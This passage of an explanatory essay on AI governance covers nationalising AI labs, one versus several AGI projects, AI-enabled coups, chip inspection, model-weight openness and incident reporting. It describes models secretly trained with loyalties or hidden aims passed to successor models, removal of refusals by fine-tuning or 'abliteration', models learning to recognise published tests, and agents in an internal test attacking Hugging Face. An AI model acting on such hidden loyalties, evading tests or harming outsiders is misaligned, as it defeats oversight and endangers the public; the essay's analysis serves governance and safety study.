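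The security argument is his most convincing one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, but warns that a national project would also be hard to set up and secure. But the government can protect a factory without owning it, as it does with private weapons makers. Theft is therefore a reason for strict security rules, and for a merger only if those rules fail. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks nationalisation would give America's rivals the lead, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software.

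The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants a takeover for nearly the opposite reason. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he argues that a handful of untrustworthy executives hold a weapon of mass destruction, plan to destroy white-collar jobs and are embedding themselves in the national security state. He would use the Defense Production Act to seize their companies and pay the owners nothing.

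One of Ackerman's examples is unfair. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but the threshold only determines when officials could block a model, and other laws on injury and death would still apply. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk. He has a better point when he complains that the public can't see inside the companies and has to guess whether their warnings are sincere.

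His plan would also have trouble in court. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to fill government orders first, but its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

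Aschenbrenner would give AI to the national security agencies because he trusts them more than he trusts executives, while Ackerman wants to take it from executives who are growing too close to those agencies. If President Trump seized the companies, the result would suit Aschenbrenner much better than it would suit Ackerman. Ackerman's goal would require Congress to create a public body independent of the president.

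Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Sam Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But he also said nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reports.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one Western project with having several. They concluded that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but that anyone who felt sure either way was overconfident.

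A merger would clearly reduce racing among American companies, which is the main danger in the race models. It would also remove the unilateralist's curse within the United States, because no other American developer could release a system that the first had judged too dangerous. But Hadshar and Davidson think that regulation could achieve part of this, and that rivals do some good by examining one another's systems and publishing safety research.

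The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get further ahead, and a country with a 12-month lead can spend six months on safety without losing its lead. But China might pool its own chips in response, try harder to steal the weights, or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. The American project could also become slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had sold it to voters as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

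A single project would not necessarily be more secure either. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it would probably keep out terrorists and small states, while China, with more skill and a stronger motive, might still get in.

They worry most that the project could concentrate power. With no competitor, fewer outsiders would know enough to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also be much closer to the president than any of several companies could be. Competing companies share their technology because they would otherwise lose customers. The government could write safeguards into the project's charter, but a monopoly could change its policy without that risk.

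Their verdict depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people who worry about it would say. Someone with a much higher estimate would care more about racing and less about tyranny. Their verdict also depends on their view in 2024 that regulating the domestic race was feasible. Two years later, Congress has passed no law to do so, which strengthens the case for a merger. But the June order against Anthropic gives more reason to fear a government that controls every model.

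In one intermediate design, a central body could train and test the most powerful models, then let several companies adapt them and sell access. In another, the companies could stay separate but need the body's approval to train anything much more capable. Both would keep some competition while giving the state control of the most dangerous step.

A merger may also not be inevitable, although some of its supporters claim it is. Training costs are rising, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both make money.

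### How a small group could seize power

Davidson and Hadshar developed their fear of concentrated power with Lukas Finnveden in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and a plot can fail because they refuse to take part. AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A president might insist that military robots follow his orders, with no clear rule for when those orders are illegal.
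- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project could have its systems trained to serve him while they appeared to serve everyone. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until it reached the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy for themselves, and use it to outwit everyone else.

Someone plotting a coup might not need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when no other troops intervened. All this assumes AI far more capable than today's. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a trigger appears. Doing this to a prominent model without colleagues noticing would still be very difficult, though it would become easier if AI systems replaced those colleagues.

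The danger of a coup is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. He trusts the state because its checks have lasted for centuries, and he cites generals who refuse illegal orders as one of them. That check disappears if obedient machines replace human soldiers. He replies that private executives with superintelligence could overthrow the government too, and Davidson and his colleagues agree. Both sides fear a coup but disagree about whether one guarded project or several rival ones would make it less likely.

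Many of the safeguards would apply equally to a state and a company. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They could have several people review the logs of how senior staff use the models, and give no single person access to a version without safeguards. Outside auditors could check the model, its training data and the code for hidden loyalties. A digital fingerprint of the weights, stored in several places, would reveal any later tampering.

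Davidson and colleagues say a state would need further rules. Nobody should be able to command enough military AI to take over the country, and legislators from every major party should know what the government's systems can do. The armed forces should also buy AI from several independent developers, so that hidden loyalties in one developer's AI could not spread to every military system. A single national project would rule out buying from several developers. It would also weaken the audits, because no outsider would have AI good enough to check the project's work. They therefore advise against centralising unless other dangers leave no choice.

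They admit that a determined leader could still remove many of these safeguards. But he would have to remove them before he had the power to ignore objections, while other people could see it and stop him.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Supporters of a national project often call it a new Manhattan Project, after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended one for AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

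The comparison fails because private companies built frontier AI, whereas Washington started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks governments have already missed their chance to monopolise frontier AI. A national project would have to take over existing companies, whose staff could resign.

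State ownership wouldn't bring much extra money either. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in a year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The same share today would be about $125 billion, well below the total that Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing power. The government could add security and legal authority, but the Manhattan Project leaked despite wartime secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949.

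The bomb project also kept going after its original purpose had faded. According to Common Dreams, the German bomb the scientists had feared was largely no longer a threat by the time the work was well under way, and wartime secrecy suppressed dissent. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, was almost the only scientist to do so. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and the United States dropped two bombs on the country within a month. A national AI project that began as a race with China might be just as hard to stop if China turned out to be far behind.

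Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, compares control of AI with control of nuclear weapons in an article for War on the Rocks. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while executives answer to investors. She concludes that oversight must bind every developer. Her argument supports public control over dangerous decisions more than public ownership. It also gives a reason to be wary of a national project, which could give a president sole authority over AI similar to the authority over nuclear weapons that most Americans dislike giving one person.

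Gibbons also compares how nuclear weapons and AI are guarded. Nuclear weapons are useful to their owners while staying under military protection, whereas an AI company earns money by letting as many people as possible use its models. The state could guard a model as tightly as a warhead, but then hardly anyone would benefit from it, and the few people with access would have a large advantage over everyone else.

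### What an international body would have to verify

A national project would still leave countries racing one another. Three designs would try to end that race:

| Design | What members must verify | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | That no member runs a rival project, copies the weights or secretly steers the system | The leader gives up its lead, and everyone shares secrets |
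| Inspection agency | Where the chips are, what each large data centre is doing, and that training runs match what developers declared | Inspectors might steal secrets or identify targets |
| Agreed halt | That nobody, anywhere, is training above the limit or automating AI research | Whoever is behind stays behind, and each side suspects the other of cheating |

The joint laboratory has the oldest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, but planned to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. China could make a similar objection to any joint AI laboratory that left the American lead intact while it was being set up.

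Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively calls a joint project feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. A related Forethought podcast discusses Intelsat, the satellite network that Western governments founded in 1964, as a model. Intelsat treated satellites as commercial infrastructure and allocated votes by investment and use. The American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and a later treaty capped any member at 40 per cent. This arrangement gave the United States a reason to join and its allies more influence over time. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. A similar AI project without China would spread power within the West, but it would not end the race with China, which worries people most.

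Altman has called for an international AI body and often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. An AI agency couldn't track models in the same way, because weights are easy to copy, but it could track the chips used to train them.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023):

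1. Governments register every advanced chip when it leaves the factory. This is feasible because very few factories can make them.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
3. Developers keep records of their training runs.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that the snapshots match the records.

Large training runs are hard to hide from such a system. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that capacity. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for California's law, would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and use as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. If a country had registered a million chips and devoted 29,000 of them to a forbidden run, a random check of 100 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 29,000. With only 3,000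 unregistered chips, the same run would take more than two and a half years.

However, the limit would have to fall over time. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, a cheat could get the same result three years later with about 1,300 chips. Newer chips are also faster, and China is learning to make its own. An agreed halt would be even harder to verify, because it would have to cover both training runs and AI agents doing research, and inspectors may mistake the agents' work for ordinary use of a data centre.

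No country has built such a system, and the nuclear precedent is mixed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they were checking, and the IAEA had to ask its members for wider powers. Agreements without inspection can fail completely. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest such programme in history.

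*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the nuclear regime remarkably successful, since few countries have the bomb, none has used it in war since 1945 and no two nuclear powers have fought directly. The last claim is wrong, because India and Pakistan fought in 1999. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of an essay from the magazine of that name, objects that the regime's success is disputed and may not last. States also built the bomb themselves, and the destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone what it could do. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of the same essay, adds that AI has had no comparable event. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, suspects that people like the nuclear analogy because the story ended well.

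The nuclear record is therefore a reason to try inspecting chips and large data centres, but not a reason to assume that a treaty will hold. Inspectors may miss a small secret project, but they would make it much harder for a state to use most of its chips in secret.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Without inspectors, a state that feared a rival's AI could attack it. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to do this. A threatened state could begin by spying, then use cyberattacks to covertly ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centres. The three argue that if every major power knew this, none would openly try to dominate the others through AI. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction".

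The scheme works differently from nuclear deterrence, which its name recalls. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an unmistakable attack, but here a state would have to strike before its rival succeeded, using uncertain intelligence about how close the rival was. It might attack a harmless project or wait too long, and a better training method can spread without any visible construction. Sabotage may only delay a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later ran many more.

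Hendrycks and his co-authors are more persuasive when they argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI. China would see a huge guarded site as a threat and know where to attack. Verified limits on AI development would be safer for both countries than sabotaging each other's projects, but each would have to let in inspectors whose reports could also help an attacker.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

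So far the US and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other of AI incidents. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping decided to start an official dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, according to the American account in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two governments added a channel for reporting incidents and planned another round of talks by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

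The September announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what the two sides would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

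Neither government has accepted inspectors or any limit on its AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up. The channel could still be valuable if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, which Beijing might mistake for an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked a nuclear explosion, even though they kept building missiles.

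Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues more generally that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government would have had no information to give China during that delay.

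## Whether secrecy or sharing is safer

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work. It encouraged researchers to publish papers and code, and offered any patents to the world. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom quotes co-founder Elon Musk as saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

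In private, the founders expected to share less later. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever was reacting to a blog post arguing that open publication could help a reckless group with enough computers build something dangerous. That summer, Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about this. Many of them feared that a few people would build the technology and choose its values.

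OpenAI then became more secretive in stages. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable text, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released that version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 it published GPT-4's test scores but not its size or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but two days later it launched GPT-5 and kept that model's weights private. Epoch AI rates gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index of general capability.

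By 2023, AI companies had both commercial and safety reasons to keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. A company's claim that its methods are too dangerous to share deserves some suspicion when those methods are worth billions.

### Bostrom's case for partial openness

Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that people who debate "openness" often mean different things by it. A developer can share its code and scientific ideas while hiding its plans, or do the reverse, and the effects will differ.

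He worried mainly about developers sharing code and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same methods, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader has less time to spare for safety. If making a system safe takes six months of extra work at the end, a developer with a two-month lead has to skip the work or let a rival pass. A safety measure that makes the system slower causes the same problem.

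But outsiders can also make AI safer, and Bostrom suspected they help more with safety than with capability. A team finds out quickly if its system performs badly, whereas it can deceive itself about safety for years. Outsiders also have less money at stake. He therefore thought developers should share their safety techniques, as long as they didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about goals, since rivals who expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to rush.

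Bostrom was less impressed by Musk's idea that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code may all share a fault, and nothing guarantees they would act in people's interests.

He also considered having developers start open and close later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Sharing does little harm while dangerous AI is far off, because the information would spread anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't really committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and one of the main reasons to be open was to reassure people that it would share them.

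### Five things a developer can share

When Bostrom wrote, code was the most valuable thing to publish. Today it is model weights, which anyone with enough chips can use immediately. His approach still works if it also covers weights and incident reports.

| What the developer shares | Who gains from release | Who gains from secrecy | Can anyone undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Researchers, small companies and users who want independence, but also criminals and hostile states | The developer, and people whom misuse would harm | No; copies keep working indefinitely |
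| Training methods | Rivals, especially those with many chips, and academics | The leading developer, and the public if it spends its lead on safety | No, but rivals often find the method themselves within months |
| Safety research | Nearly everyone | A developer that sells reliability, and defenders if the work explains how to evade a safeguard | No, but there is seldom a reason to |
| Capability results | Governments, the public and anyone who has to prepare defences | A developer that fears regulation or imitation | No, but the results soon go out of date |
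| Incident reports | Victims, regulators and other developers with the same fault | The developer's reputation, and victims whose systems are still open to attack | No, but the developer can hold back technical details until victims are safe |

Releasing dangerous model weights can't be undone, which is a good reason to withhold them. The same argument is weak for incident reports, because other developers may be running into the same fault while a report is withheld.

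### Keeping weights secret

A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers and improve its filters. Anthropic and Google could detect attempts to use their models for biological weapons only because they could see what users were asking. Secrecy also protects a developer's lead over its rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay would be much less useful if a rival already had the weights of Anthropic's best model.

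But secrecy only works if nobody steals the file containing the model's weights. The file's size slows theft. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which would take nearly 12 days to smuggle out at a megabyte a second. If the company's network capped transfers at a tenth of that speed, the theft would take almost four months. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025, but they do much less against a spy on the staff who can switch them off. "Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to attack and concluded that developers were years away from being able to resist the most capable states.

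Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies. That would give China fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He offers no evidence, though a skilful theft might leave none. If he is right, secrecy is denying American academics access to weights that Chinese spies can already get. That would be a reason to improve security rather than publish the weights, because publishing them would also give them to criminals and small states that can't steal them.

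### What people gain from open weights

Some research requires access to a model's weights. Scientists have to examine a model's internal calculations to find out how it represents a lie, and to repeat an old experiment they need a model that its developer hasn't retired. Britain's AI Security Institute uses open weights for part of its safety work, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

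Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Nobody can withdraw the model, so a business that relied on open weights would have been unaffected when the order against Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Competition lowers prices too. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 on the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

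Some people favour open models mainly for political reasons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks a few proprietary systems controlling "everyone's digital diet" are a much greater danger than any imagined catastrophe from open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a milder version of this argument, that a closed model's developer alone decides what the model may discuss, while anyone can change those choices in an open model.

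The benefits of publishing weights are limited. Developers usually don't release the training data with them, so researchers still can't trace the source of a bias. Open models also don't reduce the power of the few companies that make advanced chips. And a company that publishes the weights of one model may not do so for the next. Epoch AI's data show that Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

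### What open weights cost

Most of a closed model's safeguards, such as filters that check each question and answer, are outside the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can also undo.

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards by training it a little further on examples of harmful answers, or by editing the weights that produce refusals. Ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because one expert can alter a model and repost it. Tom's Hardware reports that people share many models altered by the second method, called "abliterated" models. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, doubts the claim that abliterated models help security research enough to outweigh the harm.

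DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after a few repeated requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, helped with attacks without any resistance when AISI and its American counterpart tested it.

Open models can also become dangerous by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that further training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the developer discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it. Tse works for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and some of his co-authors work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM. They therefore have an interest in open release, which makes their account of its dangers more believable.

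They find that removing dangerous material from the training data is the most durable safeguard. A model that never learned how to culture a virus can't be tricked into explaining it, and studies have found that such filtering doesn't harm performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information. Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because the skills needed to repair software include most of those needed to attack it.

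Tse and colleagues give too little attention to loss of control. They leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But such evidence could hardly exist before a model was able to escape human control. If an openly released model could do so, thousands of people would be running copies that its developer couldn't switch off.

### The marginal-risk test

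A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if every library has a book on the subject. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the danger is without open models.
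3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the danger worse.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps themselves and found that open image models clearly made it easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people, because anyone could adapt a model to a particular victim and run it on a phone or laptop. Automated searches for software flaws added little risk, because attackers already had other tools and the researchers knew of no successful attacks that used open models for this.

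That was in February 2024, and the same test now gives a different result for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers tried GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser developed in public, where fixes to the code are visible before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

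Skilled people have always been able to study a software patch to find the vulnerability it fixes. But an open model can now do this cheaply, and no company can see the request or ban the user. Defenders can adapt by sending out updates faster or by keeping patches private until the update is ready. The result comes from researchers, so it doesn't show how often criminals do this. Still, the marginal risk from open models is no longer low for anyone who is slow to update.

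How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on who can already use a closed model with the same abilities. If a closed model will do the same things for any paying customer, the main effect of publishing the open one is to remove the monitoring. If the closed model is available only to a few vetted organisations, as Mythos was in April, publishing an open equivalent gives everyone else an ability they didn't have before.

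Repeated use of the test can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. Each new open model may add little to the last one, but ten releases that each make an attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed together make it 63 per cent more likely. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the total from time to time. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only the risks, so it can't show whether the benefits of a release are worth them.

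### How far behind open models are

Developers of closed models can find new dangers first, which gives defenders until open models catch up to prepare. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier.

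| Estimate by | Ability tested | When | Average lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from spring and early summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

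The figures for hacking don't show a clear trend. AISI saw the gap between open and closed models narrow, but the closed models in its comparison came out before Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than any earlier model. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. AISI also found a longer lag on full simulated break-ins than on short exercises, so open models may be further behind at the long attacks that matter most.

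If freely downloadable models lag restricted ones by six or seven months, an ability that only a restricted model has in April will be free to download by October or November. That is enough time to fix a particular program but not to replace the old computers in a country's hospitals.

### Training methods

When a developer publishes a training method, the rivals that already have enough chips to use it benefit most. In a close race, publishing can remove the lead that a careful developer would have used to work on safety.

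Keeping a method secret seldom protects a developer's lead for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't explain the training method. Four months later DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results. Once rivals know that something is possible, they also know what to look for. Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and rivals can train on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation.

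A lead of a few months could still be very valuable if recursive self-improvement were under way, because a method that speeds up AI research would then help its owner find the next one. This is a good argument for keeping such methods from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a regulator, which doesn't train models.

### Safety research

Sharing safety methods while keeping weights private is the easiest compromise to defend. A developer that finds a way to detect deception in its models loses little by sharing the method, and it benefits if other developers' models become less likely to cause a disaster.

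Sharing safety research carries two risks. First, safety methods can also speed up the AI race. Researchers worked on learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, partly to align AI. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users. Second, a paper that describes a test or a monitor in detail may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could learn to recognise the test. A researcher can publish the principle and the results while keeping the exact test questions private.

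Neither complication justifies secrecy in general. Careless developers most need other people's safety methods, and they are unlikely to invent their own.

### The case against training in secret

Facts about what a developer's best model can do matter most before the model is released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for disclosing them in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He guessed that companies typically developed a new AI capability three to nine months before announcing it. He expects them to wait longer once AI can do their research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop.

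Kokotajlo's first objection is that too few people would be working on the problem. Only a few dozen would study whether the model was aligned, and about as few would decide which of their warnings to act on. They would have approved the training methods, so they would want to believe the methods had worked. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned model that they believe is aligned.

Secrecy would also remove outside checks. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president, since the White House could otherwise shut the project down when it found out. But a president who had approved the secrecy would see whistleblowers as traitors, and few other officials would know enough to object.

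Even if the model was aligned, its owners might be able to use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo once thought the answer was for good people to build such a model first. He now thinks even good people would be tempted to keep power, for instance if giving it up meant standing trial for risks they had taken earlier.

He had also believed openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to go as fast as they can whatever they hear, and expects China to find out by spying. He points out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while it was being hidden from Congress.

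This last argument is weaker than the others. American companies can't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union did, so they may learn something new from an announcement. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is close can make a team cut corners. Anthropic's delay in November also suggests that developers don't always go as fast as they can.

Companies have shared some information so far. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos and let METR publish a redacted report on the speed of Anthropic's AI progress. The public knows that something dangerous exists but can't check how dangerous it is.

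Kokotajlo wants developers to publish the scores of their best internal models once they pass certain thresholds. Developers would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. They would publish a safety case, a written argument for why the model isn't endangering people, which employees could criticise in public without asking permission. The model weights would stay secret.

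He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. The lower end of that range is more plausible, since many outsiders would lack the computing power or time for serious work. Some of the 10,000 people would also be spies, who could copy the model's answers but not its weights. But even a hundred good researchers would be a large addition to a few dozen insiders.

### Models that never leave the company

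Apollo Research worries about internal deployment for similar reasons. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company's internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards than the public one and more access to the company's code and computers. Some models might be used only inside the company, where no customer would notice a fault.

They describe two ways this could go badly wrong. In one, a model that hides its real aims helps write the training code for the next model and passes those aims on. In the other, a company automates its research and gains enormous power before anyone outside notices.

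The attack on Hugging Face by agents in an internal test later gave their concern some support, by showing that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It did not show that the two scenarios are likely.

Stix and colleagues want companies to test models for hidden aims before using them internally, and to limit which staff can use them and for what purposes. One internal body would approve these uses and another would monitor them. The company would share its test results with a few cleared officials and plan for emergencies with the government, which could offer better security and access to energy in return. Such early checks have precedent, since firms that work with dangerous microbes or new pesticides already face them before they have anything to sell.

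The law has begun to move this way, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most duties still begin at release. California requires companies to report risks from internal use and keeps the reports confidential, so they inform officials without helping rivals. But the companies write the reports themselves, and officials can't tell what is missing unless inspectors have access to the models or an employee speaks up.

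### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Companies have good reasons to hide their accidents. A report can frighten customers, invite lawsuits and show attackers an unfixed vulnerability. Airlines and pilots had the same problem, and the United States partly addressed it in 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. In return, the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for mistakes that were not deliberate.

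California has a similar system for AI. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary each year. AI changes quickly, so a yearly summary could come too late to help other developers, and it would be little use to them if it left out what went wrong. It would be better to warn other developers privately within days and publish a full account once the victims were safe.

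Reports also depend on managers who may prefer not to write them, so employees need to be able to bypass those managers. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists revealed it.

SB 53 bars large developers from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it mainly protects people whose job is to manage such risks, and an engineer on another team may see the danger first. Wiblin thinks federal protection for AI whistleblowers might win large majorities in both parties.

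An employee may also be mistaken, or reveal secrets that help a thief. If one person in a thousand is alarmed enough to go to a newspaper, that person decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The law can reduce this problem by giving the strongest protection to people who go to a regulator or a congressional committee, which can check the claim before the public hears it. People who go public also need some protection, in case the regulator does nothing.

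### Access in stages

A developer can widen access to a model in stages, rather than keeping the weights secret or giving them to everyone at once. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let selected security firms test GLM-5.3. It then sold wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests.

Tse and colleagues recommend a version of this for other developers. Before release, testers would train the model to do harm, since somebody else will do so afterwards. If even the altered model is acceptable, the developer can publish the model. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should restrict access, and if the model crosses a red line, the developer should not release it. A model that surpasses every closed one would need the most testing, including an outside audit, while one well behind the frontier would need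 little.

Staged release is sensible, but GLM-5.3 also shows its limits. Z.AI completed every stage, and by late October Epoch AI's researchers were using the model to break into Firefox. Staging reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time to fix what the early testers find. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared developers' practices and found no agreed standard for when to move to the next stage, so each company still decides for itself.

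### One discovery, handled three ways

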